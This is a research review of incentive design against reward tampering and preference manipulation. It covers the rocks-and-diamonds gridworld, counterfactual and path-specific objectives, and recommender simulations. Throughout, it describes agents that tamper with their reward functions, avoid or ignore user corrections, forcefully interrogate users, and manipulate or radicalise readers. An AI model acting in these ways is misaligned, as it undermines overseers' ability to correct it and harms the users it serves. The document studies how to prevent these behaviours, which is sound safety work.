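The implemented reward function must be private to the agent, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. Everitt and Hutter's example of a violation is an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. A reader's tastes are not private, because the reader acts on them. Suppose the reader of the invented feed opens the app only every other day, but one day of clips gets them into the habit of checking it daily in the hope of more. Counterfactual scoring still values a day of analysis at 5 and a day of clips at 2. Showing only analysis for ten days reaches the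 reader on five of them and scores 25. Showing clips for one day and analysis for the other nine scores 2 + 9 × 5 = 47. The feed scores higher by creating the habit, even though the score never uses the reader's altered tastes.

The reward function must also be uninformative about the world, so that knowing its history doesn't help predict what happens next. Otherwise an agent may have an incentive to change it just to see how the user reacts. For example, a heating system could set its owner's temperature preference to something absurd, because a quick correction would show that somebody is at home. A person's preferences and corrections nearly always reveal something of this kind, such as their income, health, company or mood.

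Finally, rewards must be state-based, meaning they may depend on where the rocks and diamonds are but not on the reward function implemented at the time. People, however, have preferences about their own preferences. If someone would have wanted, under the baseline, to come to enjoy exercise, a counterfactual score rewards the system for changing that person's real tastes. This adds an arrow to the diagram from the user's real tastes to the score, so the system again has an incentive to control those tastes. The user may well want the system to have that incentive in this case, but the diagram no longer shows that the system will leave the user's other tastes alone.

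Everitt and Hutter accept that the assumptions often won't fully hold, and recommend judging case by case how much that matters. They also restrict the analysis to a fixed intended task, so the algorithm draws one intention for the whole episode. This suits a user who always wanted diamonds better than one who is still deciding.

### Two rivals on the same board

The simplest alternative is for the agent to evaluate the whole future with its current reward function. A standard agent expects to score tomorrow's board by tomorrow's numbers, so it gains by changing them. Scoring tomorrow's board by today's numbers removes that incentive. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

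Such an agent still has to assume something about its own later actions, which will follow whatever numbers are in place at the time. If it takes this into account, it will want to keep its present numbers so that its later actions serve them. On the board, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though all its later actions will follow today's numbers, it has no reason to protect them. It then neither avoids the user nor touches the number squares, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

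Its success depends on the layout, though. The user stands directly below the agent's starting square, on the shortest path to the rocks. The agent sets out to fetch rocks, passes through the user's square, and gets its numbers corrected on the way. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and could gather rocks for the whole episode.

Direct learning, the other rival, drops the implemented reward function. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward from the start and treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2016, is one such method. If the agent knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

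| Agent | What it does on the board | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Makes both numbers positive and collects everything | Nobody minding |
| Current reward, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | A correct reward function at the start |
| Current reward, ignoring later changes | Meets the user on its way and gathers diamonds | Corrections reaching it without its help |
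| Direct learning | Visits the user, then gathers diamonds | A correct model of how feedback arises |
| Counterfactual | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds | A good baseline, and users who respond in the same way in both worlds |

Direct learning needs a model of how likely a user with given intentions is to give each piece of feedback. The agent can't learn this model from experience because it never observes the intentions, so the designer has to supply it. Designers often assume that people mostly act in ways that serve their goals, but that assumption doesn't hold for feedback the agent has corrupted.

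The 2019 version of the board has two advisers, an expert who gives correct feedback and a fool who always approves of both rocks and diamonds. A direct learner that trusts them equally may consult both and average their answers. If the expert values a diamond at +1 and a rock at −1, the average is +1 for diamonds and 0 for rocks, so the agent becomes indifferent to rocks in the goal area. The counterfactual agent gets a baseline that stays in the left half of the board, where only the expert is within reach, so it can treat the hypothetical feedback as correct. The designer still has to decide whom to trust, but does so by choosing the baseline instead of writing a formula for how a fool's feedback arises.

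Everitt and Hutter argue in the revised version that the counterfactual approach avoids having to specify how feedback arises. The agent can observe the implemented reward function, so it can learn from experience how visiting the user changes that function. This works if the causes of those changes are learnable and are the same in the real and hypothetical worlds. The user on the board meets that condition because it applies the same correction every time. A person who has spent a year with an assistant may correct it by different standards than someone who has just met it. If the system doesn't model that change, a year of real corrections will mislead it about what the same person would have wanted under the baseline.

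The argument also claims more than the algorithm in the paper's appendix supports. For that algorithm, someone still has to provide a prior over the user's possible intentions and a model of how each intention leads to changes in the reward function. The 2019 version made the more modest claim that the counterfactual agent may be less sensitive to some errors in the model. For instance, it doesn't matter how the designer labels or parameterises the possible intentions, as long as the predictions about feedback under the baseline stay the same.

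### Corrections that would never have happened

Just as the counterfactual child ignores its mother's later regret, a counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that its own behaviour provoked. For example, suppose an assistant's baseline is to ask for instructions and wait. The real assistant starts to reorganise the user's calendar, and the user tells it never to move family dinners. The user would not have given this instruction under the baseline, because the assistant would not have touched the calendar. The counterfactual reward function therefore doesn't include the instruction, and the assistant can go on moving the dinners.

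I think this is the most damaging objection to the method, because so many corrections respond to something a system has just done. In 2019 Everitt and Hutter expected real feedback to update the agent's goal as the user wished, if the agent's model was good enough to apply the lesson to the hypothetical feedback. But with the dinners, a better model only makes the assistant more certain that the user would have said nothing. A baseline that described possible actions and asked for objections might help, but the designer would have to anticipate which actions to describe. Direct learning can fail similarly if the agent dismisses a correction because its model wrongly treats it as uninformative.

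The counterfactual agent also keeps an incentive to extract information. Suppose it thinks rocks and diamonds are equally likely to be what the user would have chosen. Putting either in the goal area then earns 0 points on average, while knowing which one the user would have chosen lets the agent earn 1 point per step. With 100 steps left, a reliable answer is worth nearly 100 points, and the reward function on this board doesn't penalize any way of getting it. Everitt and Hutter mention that this could lead to forceful interrogation of the user. The counterfactual agent satisfies Armstrong and colleagues' condition of uninfluenceable learning, but that condition doesn't prevent such interrogation, which can speed up learning without steering its result.

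Current-reward optimisation has a stronger guarantee, because an agent that ignores later changes to its reward function has no reason to influence that function at all, even to gain information. The guarantee needs only the privacy and state-based assumptions. But the agent also has no reason to repair a broken channel to the user or to prepare for a correction it could have foreseen. Direct learning and counterfactual agents can plan for several possible corrections at once, which may make them more careful about side effects.

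Everitt and Hutter's reply to these costs is to combine the methods. The agent would use counterfactual or direct learning to work out its reward, but would ignore the possibility that someone might later change the learning process. It would then have no reason to resist such a change. If the user found that the assistant kept moving dinners, they could replace the learning process with one that always returns the reward function currently in force. From then on the agent would be a current-reward optimiser, and ordinary corrections would count again. (The 2019 version also suggested running several kinds of agent together and letting them vote on, or veto, one another's plans.)

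The combination does give the user a way out, but the user has to notice the problem and have access to the learning process, which is much more than telling an assistant to stop. The agent has no incentive to keep that access working, and a user whose tastes the system has already changed may see nothing to correct.

### What researchers have built since

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) is the most recent implementation in this line, and it implements current-reward optimisation. It adds a check to standard deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate the value of actions. When an experience brings a reward that differs from what the agent's reward model predicted, the method simulates two short courses of further training, one with the experience and one without it. It scores both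 resulting policies by the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it would lower the score.

They tested it on a version of rocks and diamonds in which a diamond earns 1 point per step and a rock loses 1, but the agent can use a switch that raises the recorded reward for a rock to 10. The ordinary learner exploited the switch. The agent with the check kept its preference for diamonds and eventually performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over ten runs. The same held for three other gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, where the checks made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

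The method needs a starting set of experiences without tampering. In the rocks and diamonds experiment, the agent first trained on a board without the switch, so it began with the right goal, whereas Everitt and Hutter's agent begins with the wrong one. The check would probably make an agent that had learned to want rocks discard the user's correction, because learning from it would lead to fewer rocks. Opryshko and colleagues warn that poor initial estimates can entrench bad preferences. Their results are good evidence that the check can protect a correct goal from tampering, but they don't test whether a user can still correct a wrong one.

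Everitt and colleagues' own experiments also left out the counterfactual agent. Their post compares a standard agent, which soon learns to tamper, with a current-reward agent, which doesn't. The current-reward agent keeps separate estimates for collecting rocks and collecting diamonds, and follows whichever the current reward function favours. Everitt and colleagues name practical and scalable algorithms as an important next step. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) scaled a different remedy up to complex 3D environments. Their agents learn from approval of actions, and the method separates the action that gets feedback from the action the agent takes.

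Nobody seems to have published an implementation of the counterfactual reward agent at scale, or even on the rocks-and-diamonds board. The closest is the agent Armstrong and colleagues trained in the twelve-square banker-and-doctor environment. Lack of urgency may once have been a reason, since the post described reward tampering as beyond the abilities of current agents in most environments. That had begun to change by 2025, when *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cited evidence that frontier AI systems are capable of weak forms of reward tampering in scenarios researchers set up for the purpose.

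The amount of computation required is a more lasting obstacle. The algorithm in the appendix evaluates every possible policy. With four moves and only ten steps, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences of moves, before counting policies that respond to what the agent sees. A practical version would have to search far more selectively, and would also need a learned model of the user that stays accurate under a baseline the system rarely follows.

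For systems that answer questions, Everitt and Hutter point to a simpler scheme that Armstrong proposed in 2017, which doesn't require simulating a hypothetical world. A random draw decides whether anyone reads the answer, and only unread answers count towards the score. An unread answer can't have changed what happened afterwards, so the system gains nothing by influencing its readers. The scheme is harder to apply to a news feed. A reader who sees nothing from the feed today still has tastes shaped by earlier use, so the designer would have to withhold the feed from some readers from the beginning.

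## The news feed scored by readers' original opinions

A designer who can't withhold a feed from part of its audience could instead model each reader's opinions before the feed has affected them, and keep scoring the feed by that model. Everitt and colleagues propose this for their post recommender. Its designers want it to adapt to the user's interests and collect clicks, but not to show polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable.

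### Which arrow goes

A recommender rewarded for real clicks has a control incentive over the opinions its posts produce, which the diagram labels "influenced" opinions. For example, emotional users may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong emotions now can raise the click rate later. The diagram also contains a model of the user's original opinions, which the system uses to choose a series of posts.

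Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an earlier version of the same work, point out that this incentive needs two links. The posts must change the user's opinions, and the changed opinions must affect the score. They see little that a designer can do about the first link, so they cut the second. In the new diagram the system earns predicted clicks, which depend on the posts and on the model of the user's original opinions:

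- before: posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- after: posts → influenced opinions, with no arrow going any further

The posts still change the user, but the change no longer affects the score. The direct arrow from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the system still scores higher by showing posts the original user would have clicked on.

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example where this works. A site suggests five posts in turn, each linked from the one before, and a user who doesn't click leaves. The user clicks on a cat post half the time. The user clicks on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who does so becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on every later one. If all five links count, the expected numbers of clicks are these:

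| Suggestions | By real clicks | By original opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The ordinary recommender shows pandas. The one scored by original opinions treats every panda post as a 40% chance and shows cats.

### A model trained on the wrong readers

The diagram doesn't show whether the model of the original opinions is accurate. Everitt and colleagues warn that it must predict what the user would click on with their original opinions, without the influence of posts they have read since.

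Suppose the designer of the invented feed of analysis and clips fits a click model to the records of readers who spent ten days with the feed, and then freezes the model. It has learned that clips score badly on the first day and very well afterwards, so it predicts a score of 74 for ten days of clips and 50 for ten days of analysis. No arrow runs from the reader's actual tastes to this score, so by the theorem the feed has no control incentive over them. Yet its best plan is still to show clips throughout, as under real-time scoring, even to a reader whose tastes could not change.

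Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own. In the invented feed, such a model would learn the first-day values of 5 and 2, and analysis would score higher, 50 to 20. Carey and colleagues mention two ways to do this. The model can assume that posts have independent effects, or the designer can train it on users who each saw only one post.

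The commenter with the pandas thinks the independence assumption false in practice. Showing one post per user would work, but it would leave so little data that recommendations might become much worse, whether one measures them by engagement or by satisfaction. The commenter also notices an assumption hidden in the diagram, which is that the system has a fairly accurate model of each individual's original opinions. One person's past clicks may not be enough to build it. Platforms can pool clicks from many people and sort users into interest groups, but then it becomes hard to separate what a user thought before seeing the posts from what they thought afterwards. (A later section describes an attempt to estimate initial tastes from clicks.)

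### Frozen opinions or a world without the feed

Later papers describe the proposal in two incompatible ways. Farquhar and colleagues call it a frozen preference model, meaning that the designer learns the user's preferences once and holds them fixed. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes it as using the preferences the user would have had if they had not interacted with the system.

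The 2021 paper supports Farquhar and colleagues. The reward comes from a model trained separately to predict the clicks of the "original user". The diagram has nodes for the user's initial and final opinions, but none for the opinions the user would have developed without the recommender. In this report's terms, this is scoring by original preferences.

The two descriptions agree as long as only the feed changes the reader. They differ for the invented reader who would have tired of analysis even without the feed. A feed scored by frozen opinions still gets credit for predicted clicks on analysis, and detecting that the reader has lost interest would not raise its score.

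Farquhar and colleagues treat a fixed state as a fallback for when the designer can record the starting state and expects relatively little change. That may suit a single evening's reading, but it is a poor fit for an account kept for ten years. Taking a new record every month would capture changes the feed didn't cause, but it would also capture the feed's effects on the reader over the previous month. In the invented feed, showing clips for one day before a new record would be enough to make clips the best plan from then on.

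Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), extends the 2021 paper and redraws the second diagram. The system is now scored by the clicks the reader would have given after viewing "inert" posts, which don't change anybody's preferences. A node for counterfactual opinions, which depend on the original opinions and the inert posts, replaces the frozen model. This version allows the reader's opinions to change for reasons unconnected with the feed. It is close to Ashton and Franklin's description, and matches it better than the paper they cite does. However, the thesis uses inert posts as the comparison, whereas they describe the absence of the system.

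The redrawn version is harder to build. Someone could have asked readers about their original opinions, but as Carey notes, experiments can't establish the hypothetical clicks without further assumptions about how people behave. Ashton and Franklin's objection, that some users welcome the change a recommender causes, applies to both versions.

### The sword and the mace

Armstrong and Gorman argue that the scheme can fail even when a designer knows the original opinions perfectly. Their example is a mobile game that chooses each new player's first opponent. One tactic, for which they cite a patent, is to match the newcomer with a stronger player who carries an expensive item. The newcomer loses, decides that the item made the difference and buys it.

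To remove this incentive, the designer scores the matchmaking system by what the newcomer would have paid if their original ranking of the items had replaced the influenced one, with everything else unchanged. The objection concerns the things left unchanged.

In the first version of the example, the shop sells a plain longsword and a flashy sword that costs more but is no better. The newcomer knows at the start that the two are equally good. Losing to either sword teaches the newcomer that swords are useful, but only losing to the flashy one changes the ranking. With the original ranking put back, the newcomer would buy the cheaper sword in both cases. The system gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword. (It gains nothing by avoiding that opponent either. Armstrong and Gorman remark that such schemes often leave the bad policy available and only remove part of the reason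 to choose it.)

The second version replaces the flashy sword with an expensive mace, again no better than the longsword. A mace handles differently, so a newcomer who loses to one also starts to learn how to use it. With invented prices of $5 for the longsword and $20 for the mace, the possibilities are:

| Opponent's weapon | What the newcomer learns to use | Newcomer's ranking | Newcomer pays |
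| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longsword | Sword | Equal, as before | $5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | $20 |
| Mace | Mace | Equal, as before | Nobody knows |

The scheme needs the figure in the last row, but no newcomer is ever in that position, because losing to a mace always changes both the skill and the ranking. The system has to extrapolate, and the data allow many answers. A simple family of models shows this:

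price = 5 + 15 × (w × skill + (1 − w) × ranking),

where skill is 1 if the newcomer has learned to use a mace, ranking is 1 if the newcomer prefers it, and both are otherwise 0. The number w, between 0 and 1, is the share of the extra $15 that the model attributes to skill. Every value of w fits the first two rows perfectly. For the last row, the model predicts 5 + 15w.

If w is 0, the prediction is $5 and the scheme works. For any other value, the opponent with the mace scores higher. A fitting method that favors small coefficients would divide the credit evenly, predict $12.50 and keep recommending the mace. This agrees with Armstrong and Gorman's more general argument that the correlation between the manipulative choice and high spending will usually survive the correction, though it may weaken.

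More data might fill in the last row, but the people it comes from may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The artist's ranking stays the same, so the system would use the artist's behavior to decide how to treat everyone else.

The same thing can happen in a feed. Posts that convert a reader to a conspiracy theory also teach the reader the theory's vocabulary and main figures. If the click model attributes the reader's later clicks to this knowledge, it will predict many clicks for a reader who has the knowledge but still holds the original opinions. The feed then scores highest by showing the posts that convert people.

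Farquhar and colleagues give a case in which a feed can radicalise its readers even if its model makes no mistake. Suppose the posts that most interest a reader, given their present world-view, would also radicalise them. If the reader, with their original opinions, would click on six in ten alarming posts and four in ten calm ones, a feed scored correctly by those opinions shows the alarming ones. It radicalises its readers even though their radicalisation adds nothing to its score.

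### The replies

A member of Everitt's group accepted in a reply under the post that a system may still influence a variable even without a control incentive, particularly when the variable is statistically related to the score. The group had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can act as a proxy for another, as skill with the mace does for the ranking. The thesis later adds a separate concept, the impact incentive, for a system's tendency to influence something whether or not doing so helps its score.

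Armstrong answered that "side effect" understates the danger, because the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The mace example supports this, since a matchmaking system with w set to 1 chooses the same opponent as one with no correction.

The commenter with the pandas proposes treating skill the same way as the ranking. If the system must predict the payment with both at their original values, the two opponents score $5 each and the gain disappears. But in Armstrong and Gorman's diagram the opponent affects the payment only through skill and ranking, so fixing both gives the system no reason to prefer either opponent. The commenter replies that a real game has other routes to the payment. For example, an opponent who took all of the newcomer's possessions would force them to buy replacements. A reviewer of the post likewise expects the scheme to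 work in most cases if some route avoids the problematic variables.

However, each variable the designer holds fixed makes the system worse at its job, and the commenter observes that a designer who fixed enough of them might as well choose opponents at random. A feed's designer could hold readers' opinions fixed, then their vocabulary, mood and habits. Much of what makes a post worth reading is its effect on one of these, so the score would gradually stop measuring whether the posts were any good.

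Armstrong and Gorman prefer a different kind of counterfactual, based on a future random event that none of the system's present choices can affect. Such an event shares no information with anything the system does now, so the problem in the last row doesn't arise. Armstrong's scheme for question-answering systems uses an event of this kind, a random draw that determines which answers anyone reads. A reader's opinions don't meet this condition, because the feed affects them directly.

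None of this refutes the theorem about incentives, and the reviewer notes that the post doesn't seem to question it. In the mace example, the score uses the original ranking whatever happens to the real one, so changing the real ranking does not in itself raise the score. The objection shows that a system can do harm without having an incentive to. It also weakens the claim, which many designers would want to make, that a system without the incentive will at least not act like a manipulator.

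The mace is a prediction error, which a designer could correct by finding the right newcomers, or by setting w to 0 if there were good reason to. The radicalising posts involve no error, so a better model of the original reader would only help the feed find them more reliably. To rule them out, a designer has to know that influence nobody aimed at readers' opinions rarely harms those opinions, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Carey writes that it is still an open question when this condition holds, both for the recommender and for the other examples in his thesis.

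## The recommender that ignores its effect on tastes

Farquhar and colleagues introduced stability as part of a method for training systems that can affect things like a reader's opinions. They call such things delicate state, meaning parts of the world that are both subtle (it is hard to write a reward for them) and manipulable (deliberate action on them can easily do harm). The rest of the world is robust state, and a designer can reward effects on it in the usual way. For example, a recommender's designers may know exactly how much to penalize it for the bandwidth its videos use, but not how much to reward or penalize it for changing somebody's politics.

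A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of political views, or people may not trust the designers to write one. A clear rule may be unenforceable, as when a system that rewrites its reward function also deletes the penalty for rewriting it. The law may forbid a reward, such as one for moving a market price. The designers may also want to keep roles separate, as judges do when they apply the law without regard to political consequences.

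Farquhar and colleagues' method is meant for states that are stable but manipulable, meaning that they are unlikely to change by accident but can be changed on purpose. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They also compare it to a project that users can delete only after typing "Delete my_repo", a step that prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder. A password would help with both. They offer as a hypothesis that political beliefs may be like this, since most people go on thinking for themselves under influences from many directions.

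### Scoring an action by its other effects

What a feed shows today can affect its later score by changing whether the reader clicks, whether they come back tomorrow, and what they like. The path-specific objective counts every effect except those that pass through the reader's tastes. The system scores a candidate action a in three steps.

1. Work out how the reader's tastes would develop from now on if the system took a default action, ā, instead.
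2. Simulate the future that follows a. Wherever the reader's tastes would affect anything, use the tastes from step 1.
3. Add up the rewards in this simulated future.

In symbols,

score(a) = U(a, π; Z = Z_ā),

where U is the total reward, π is the policy the system expects to follow after this action, Z stands for the reader's tastes at every later time, and Z_ā for the values those tastes would have after the default action. The underlying definition, which Judea Pearl gave in 2001, also subtracts the total reward for the default action. That amount is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out doesn't change which action scores highest.

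The causal influence diagram has no path from the action to the tastes, so by the theorem on control incentives the system has no incentive to control them. It also has no incentive to keep them as they are. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their approach from methods that penalise any change in tastes. Those methods would discourage a feed from showing a reader a good argument.

Several earlier proposals are special cases of the path-specific objective, including the counterfactual reward agent from the rocks-and-diamonds board. That agent relies on the assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the agent, which a reader's tastes violate. The path-specific objective doesn't need this assumption because it uses the hypothetical tastes throughout the simulated future, not only in the final scoring.

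The reader who opened the app every other day began opening it daily after one day of clips. Counterfactual scoring rewarded the feed for creating this habit, giving a day of clips followed by analysis 47 points, against 25 for analysis throughout. If the habit comes from a new taste for clips, the reader in the path-specific simulation never acquires that taste and keeps opening the app every other day. A day of clips followed by analysis then scores only 2 + 4 × 5 = 22, so analysis throughout is the better plan, still at 25. But if clips create the habit directly, and the designer has classed habits as robust state, the feed still gets its 47 points.

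### Three ways to fill in the tastes

Step 1 requires forecasting tastes in a world that doesn't happen. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this, which differ in how they treat the hypothetical reader who would have tired of analysis after five days anyway.

| Method | Tastes used in the score | The reader who would have tired of analysis | What the designer needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
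| Policy baseline | Those the reader would develop under a trusted policy, such as random recommendations | Tires of it in the simulation too | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | Those that follow from an assumed rule of drift | Tires of it only if the rule includes boredom | Knowledge of how tastes usually move |
| Fixed state | Those the reader has when the system decides | Never tires of it | A record of present tastes, and little change to come |

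They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as heuristics for when a designer can't simulate enough. Whichever method the designer chooses, the filled-in tastes must not depend on the action being evaluated, even indirectly, or the incentive to influence tastes would return. Filling in the tastes that the system's own behaviour would produce would result in ordinary reinforcement learning.

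### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can take a long route, which is slow and earns little reward, or a faster short route where a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into the river alongside. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
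| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the long way | 1 point, and the episode ends | 1 point, and the episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls in, for 0 points | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short way, which earns 10 points. The designers' true score, which the agent never sees, subtracts 11 for barging, leaving the agent with −1. The path-specific agent uses a fixed state, so it scores every plan as if the person will stay on the path. Under that assumption, the short way achieves nothing even after barging, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1 point by either score.

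In this example, the designers could have put the penalty in the reward themselves. The method is for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be. The example is simple so that readers can check the result against a known answer.

If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. It updates its record of the person's position before each decision, so it now scores plans as if the person will stay in the river, and the short way is worth 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that acts at random 10% of the time and sometimes barges by mistake. It averaged 1.43 points by the ordinary reward and 0.9 by the true score, which implies that it barged in about one episode in twenty. An agent that avoided the short way after a mistake would have had a lower true score, because it would have received the penalty without getting the ice cream.

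That seems sensible for the ice cream, though one might want the agent to help the person out first. It is more troubling for a feed. Suppose the invented feed of analysis and clips picks an item at random one day in ten, as many learning systems do to explore. It then shows a clip by chance on about 5% of days, and about 40% of readers will see at least one within ten days (1 − 0.95¹⁰). One clip is enough to change this reader's tastes for good. If the feed renews its record before each decision, it will show those readers clips from then on, even though it never planned to change their tastes. A record fixed on the first day would avoid this, but it would also treat readers' opinions as frozen.

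### Twenty recommenders and their users

Farquhar and colleagues ran a test closer to their real concern, reusing a simulation from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020). That paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied a related problem in which learners change the data they will later receive. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. If it learns only from whether its latest prediction was right, it can't learn that the second method improves its accuracy. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they wanted to know what could reveal it.

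The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often its users turn up, and a level of interest in each type of article.

1. The simulation draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses an article type for the top position, and the user clicks on something according to their interests.
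3. That user type's loyalty changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
4. Its interest in that type of article goes up by 0.003, and the simulation rescales its interests so that their overall size stays the same.

The third rule represents people leaving a service that doesn't suit them. The fourth represents the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered before. Krueger and colleagues call the result an extremely crude representation of reality.

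The network learns only to predict the next click. The experiment adds an outer process, population-based training, in which 20 recommenders run side by side, each with its own copy of the users, and every ten steps copies of the most accurate recommenders replace the least accurate. This process can favour a recommender whose past choices have made its users predictable, even though no network plans for that. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests move faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

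### Swapping the users around

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. The recommenders rotate through the copies of the user population, so if one has made its users predictable, another recommender soon gets those users.

The first test was a small game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step, so an agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should never cooperate. Agents trained without the outer process almost never cooperated, but agents trained with it and a large population often did. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its original level.

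Even without an outer process, a simple Q-learner that gave no weight to future rewards settled into cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, from a starting point chosen to encourage this. It had learned that steps on which it cooperated tended to have higher rewards, because it had usually cooperated on the step before as well. Giving no weight to future rewards is evidently not enough to make a learner short-sighted.

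In the recommender simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed when it was combined with population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to this case because the copies of the user population become different from each other, so what works on one set of users may not work on the next. Farquhar and colleagues add that each recommender eventually returns to users it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive to influence them but doesn't remove it.

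### Leaving taste out of the selection score

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate, and their loyalty as robust, on the view that a service may try to win loyalty by being good. They ran 20 recommenders for 2,000 steps and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. The path-specific objective entered at the point where population-based training decides which recommenders to copy. Instead of accuracy on the users as they now were, the selection used a score computed with substitute interests:

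- for the fixed state, the interests users had at the start;
- for the policy baseline, the interests they would have developed under uniformly random recommendations;
- for the state baseline, interests in which each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

All three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more. None of them meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping looked good at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and the drift larger.

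Loyalty changed about as fast as it did without the intervention. Farquhar and colleagues count this as a success, since they had not classed loyalty as delicate. But losing users who are hard to predict was one of the two effects that worried Krueger and colleagues, and path-specific scoring does not address it unless the designer classes loyalty as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

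Interests also drifted when the recommendations were random, because users in the simulation always become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows the same topics more often than a random one, so it causes faster drift whether or not it has an incentive to. The experiment shows that path-specific scoring can remove the part of the drift that selection was adding. It can't show how large that part would be on a real platform, where tastes may not follow the simulation's rule.

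### Is anyone's taste stable?

Tastes are unstable in this simulation, so removing the recommender's incentive to change them does not protect users from its accidental effects. Farquhar and colleagues say that one example can prove a system unstable, but that stability seems hard to prove. Anything that can be manipulated can be harmed by some behaviour, so stability depends on whether the expected behaviour is harmless, which is an empirical question and a matter of degree. They think stability is a reasonable assumption for things that can be isolated, such as the code of a reward function, or that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. Tastes in films or videos have been exposed to less of this pressure.

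*SimUSER* (2025) describes a test in which language models played 50 users of a service that recommended only action and horror films. The service wasn't designed to change anyone's tastes, but the simulated users came to rate those genres more highly, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and generally gave lower ratings to very different ones. This is what one would expect if tastes are unstable. It is weak evidence about people, however, because the language models may be reproducing text in their training data about the effects of repeated exposure.

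In the mathematical model in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), stability depends on the user's behavior. Users who always click end up with an opinion different from their initial one. Users who gradually reduce their use drift back to their initial opinion, but only by eventually leaving the platform.

### One reader, two first days

Another problem is that no experiment on real users can determine the path-specific score without further assumptions when the future has more than one step.

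Suppose that what a feed shows a reader on the first day affects whether they come back on the second. The path-specific score should count the extra chance of a click when the reader comes back, but ignore the effect of coming back on their later tastes. To score clips against a default of analysis, the designer has to know whether this reader would come back after clips, and what tastes the same reader would have acquired after analysis. The designer can't observe both, because the reader gets either clips or analysis on the first day.

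An invented example shows why a bigger trial wouldn't help. Readers who come back acquire a taste for the site's columnists, and the others don't. The feed earns 10 points from each reader who has come back and has the taste, and nothing from anyone else. Half the readers come back after analysis, and half come back after clips. In one population, the same half comes back after either kind of item. In the other, each reader comes back after one kind but not the other.

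| | The same half comes back either way | Opposite halves come back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average points in a trial of analysis | 5 | 5 |
| Average points in a trial of clips | 5 | 5 |
| Path-specific score of clips | 5 | 0 |

In the second population, everyone who would come back after clips would have stayed away after analysis and never acquired the taste. Every trial gives the same results in both populations, but their path-specific scores differ.

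Statisticians call a variable like whether the user comes back a recanting witness, because it has to be given one value for one route and a different value for another. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the theorem that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005: if the diagram has no hidden variables, data can determine the effect along a chosen set of routes if and only if there is no recanting witness. (Farquhar and colleagues restate the theorem with an extra "not", which reverses it, but they draw the right conclusion.) With a single step, the routes separate at the action itself, so there is no recanting witness.

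We can get a number by assuming more. If a reader's reactions to the two first days were independent, a quarter of readers would count and clips would score 2.5, which is wrong for both populations in the table. A weaker and more common assumption, that chance affects each variable in the diagram independently, doesn't determine how one reader's two reactions are related. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) notes that this assumption isn't enough when there is a recanting witness.

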